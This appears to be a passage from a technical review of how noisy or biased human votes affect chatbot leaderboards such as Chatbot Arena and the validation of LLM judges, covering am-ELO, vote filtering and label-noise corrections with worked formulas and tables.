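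These are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes for their effect on the ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. The tests show that the top two models were practically tied, not that ordinary noise makes the whole ranking meaningless.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, come closer to testing ordinary noise. They gave random labels to 10% of the Chatbot Arena votes, to imitate indifferent visitors, and tracked three models. One stayed in 21st place, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one rose from 39th to 34th. The last model had fallen two places when only 5% of votes were random, so these movements look like chance reshuffling among close competitors. The test didn't cover the top-ranked models.

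Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. If the leader scores 1,500 and the runner-up 1,494, each with a margin of 5 points, the intervals overlap and either could be first. A ranking based on confidence intervals is harder to overturn. In tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, moving one model's entire interval above another's took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing their scores. But the intervals cover only chance variation in the votes, so they don't account for a bias that voters share, such as a liking for long answers, which shifts the whole interval.

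### Ranking models and voters together

Leaderboards could also give less weight to unreliable voters. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates an ability for each voter along with the models' scores. It uses the same formula as the judge-aware model of Xu and colleagues, with ability in place of sensitivity. A voter with a negative ability tends to prefer the model with the lower score. Changing the sign of every score and every ability would fit the votes equally well, so Liu and colleagues require the abilities to add up to 1. This assumes that most people vote responsibly.

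The researchers tested am-ELO on votes from Chatbot Arena. They started with 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses and kept only the 42 voters who had cast at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes. Modelling differences between voters improved predictions slightly. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss rose from 0.750 to 0.758, with a margin of about 0.007 on each figure. The final ranking was close to the ordinary one. The paper highlights one correction, which put Vicuna-7B above Koala-13B, but a version that ignores differences between voters made the same correction.

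The benefits were clearer in simulations where Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half of the voters, for example by reversing them. With am-ELO, the ranking changed only about 30% as much as with the standard methods, and nearly all the corrupted voters received negative ability estimates. A real leaderboard would gain less if most of its visitors vote only a few times.

Huang, Wang and colleagues filtered votes without estimating anyone's ability. They counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, ignored all votes from browsers that mostly failed this test, and removed other votes that looked noisy. This left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off topic, so these easy checks would have caught very few of the votes that the researchers rejected.

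Like MACE, am-ELO can rate annotators with unusual tastes as poor judges. Zhao and colleagues found that on open-ended questions, agreement between annotators is a poor measure of how carefully they worked. Four motivated students with clear guidelines and unlimited time compared essays on five qualities, and their Fleiss's kappa never exceeded 0.27. The researchers suggest comparing annotators' overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes, since annotators who disagree on single examples often agree on which models are better.

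Model rankings can differ between groups of voters. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings to Arena votes in different languages, and Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers fitted rankings for groups with as few as 50 votes and tested them on the same votes.

They also point out that about two thirds of decisive votes cancel out because another voter chose the opposite winner for the same two models. This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups of voters than it seems. If one model beats another 60% of the time, 80% of the votes cancel out even if all voters have the same tastes and only the prompt determines which model wins.

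### Checking automated judges against noisy labels

Checking an automated judge depends on the labels of individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is little comfort. The same arithmetic applies as for win rates. Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge is right with probability a, and a fraction e of the human labels is wrong. If the judge and the labels make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

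measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

| True accuracy of the judge | 5% of labels wrong | 15% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| 80% | 77% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A perfect judge is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong, and the measured difference between a good judge and a mediocre one shrinks. If researchers know e, the fraction of labels that are wrong, perhaps because experts rechecked a sample, they can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

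This correction fails if the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on a fraction s of comparisons, the measured accuracy is a − e + 2s, where a is the judge's true accuracy and e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong because annotators overrate long answers. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score 81.5%. A judge that is right only 85% of the time but has the same bias as the annotators, and so makes two thirds of its mistakes on the same comparisons (s = 0.10), would score 90% and rank above the more accurate judge.

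The choice of annotators also affects the score. Jha compared three open-weight language models with MultiPref's two pools, using comparisons on which each model gave the same verdict in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

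Jha planned the main analysis in advance and kept the inconsistent verdicts in it. The differences were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges they could have been due to chance.

The judges may share crowd workers' tastes, perhaps because developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences. Noisier expert labels could also explain the gap. In the table of label errors above, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% scores 71% against a pool with 15% of its labels wrong and 65% against a pool with 25% wrong. Jha rejects this explanation because noise would give the best judge the largest gap, whereas the most consistent judge had the smallest. But the most consistent judge may not be the most accurate, and the margins of error for the three gaps overlap, so noise remains a possible cause.

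The way researchers prompt a judge can matter more than whose labels they use. The three models picked a different output on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two outputs swapped positions. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the judge gave the same answer as before on 47% of comparisons.

Noisy labels are unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4o agreed so poorly with the inferred labels in CrowdRAG-25. Its alpha ranged from 0.00 for deep coverage to 0.16 for logical coherence. If 86% of such labels are right, as estimated earlier, a perfect judge would reach an alpha of about 0.72, or less if many responses were equally good.

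GPT-4o also had weaknesses that don't depend on the human labels. When Gienapp and colleagues reversed the order of the responses, alpha between its judgements of deep coverage in the two orders was at most 0.38. Its answers to the seven questions were highly correlated (0.64 to 0.86 on average, depending on the question and the prompt), which suggests that they mostly reflected one general preference.

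Researchers can also use human labels to correct an automated judge, not just to grade it. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) combines the judge's predictions with a smaller number of human labels, which correct the judge's bias in the final ranking. The method targets human preferences, so it would keep any preference for longer outputs that the annotators share.

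To test a judge fairly, researchers can set aside one annotator's votes, infer labels from the other annotators' votes, and measure how well both the judge and the held-out annotator match those labels. Random errors in the labels lower both scores, so the comparison shows whether the judge does as well as an annotator from the same pool.
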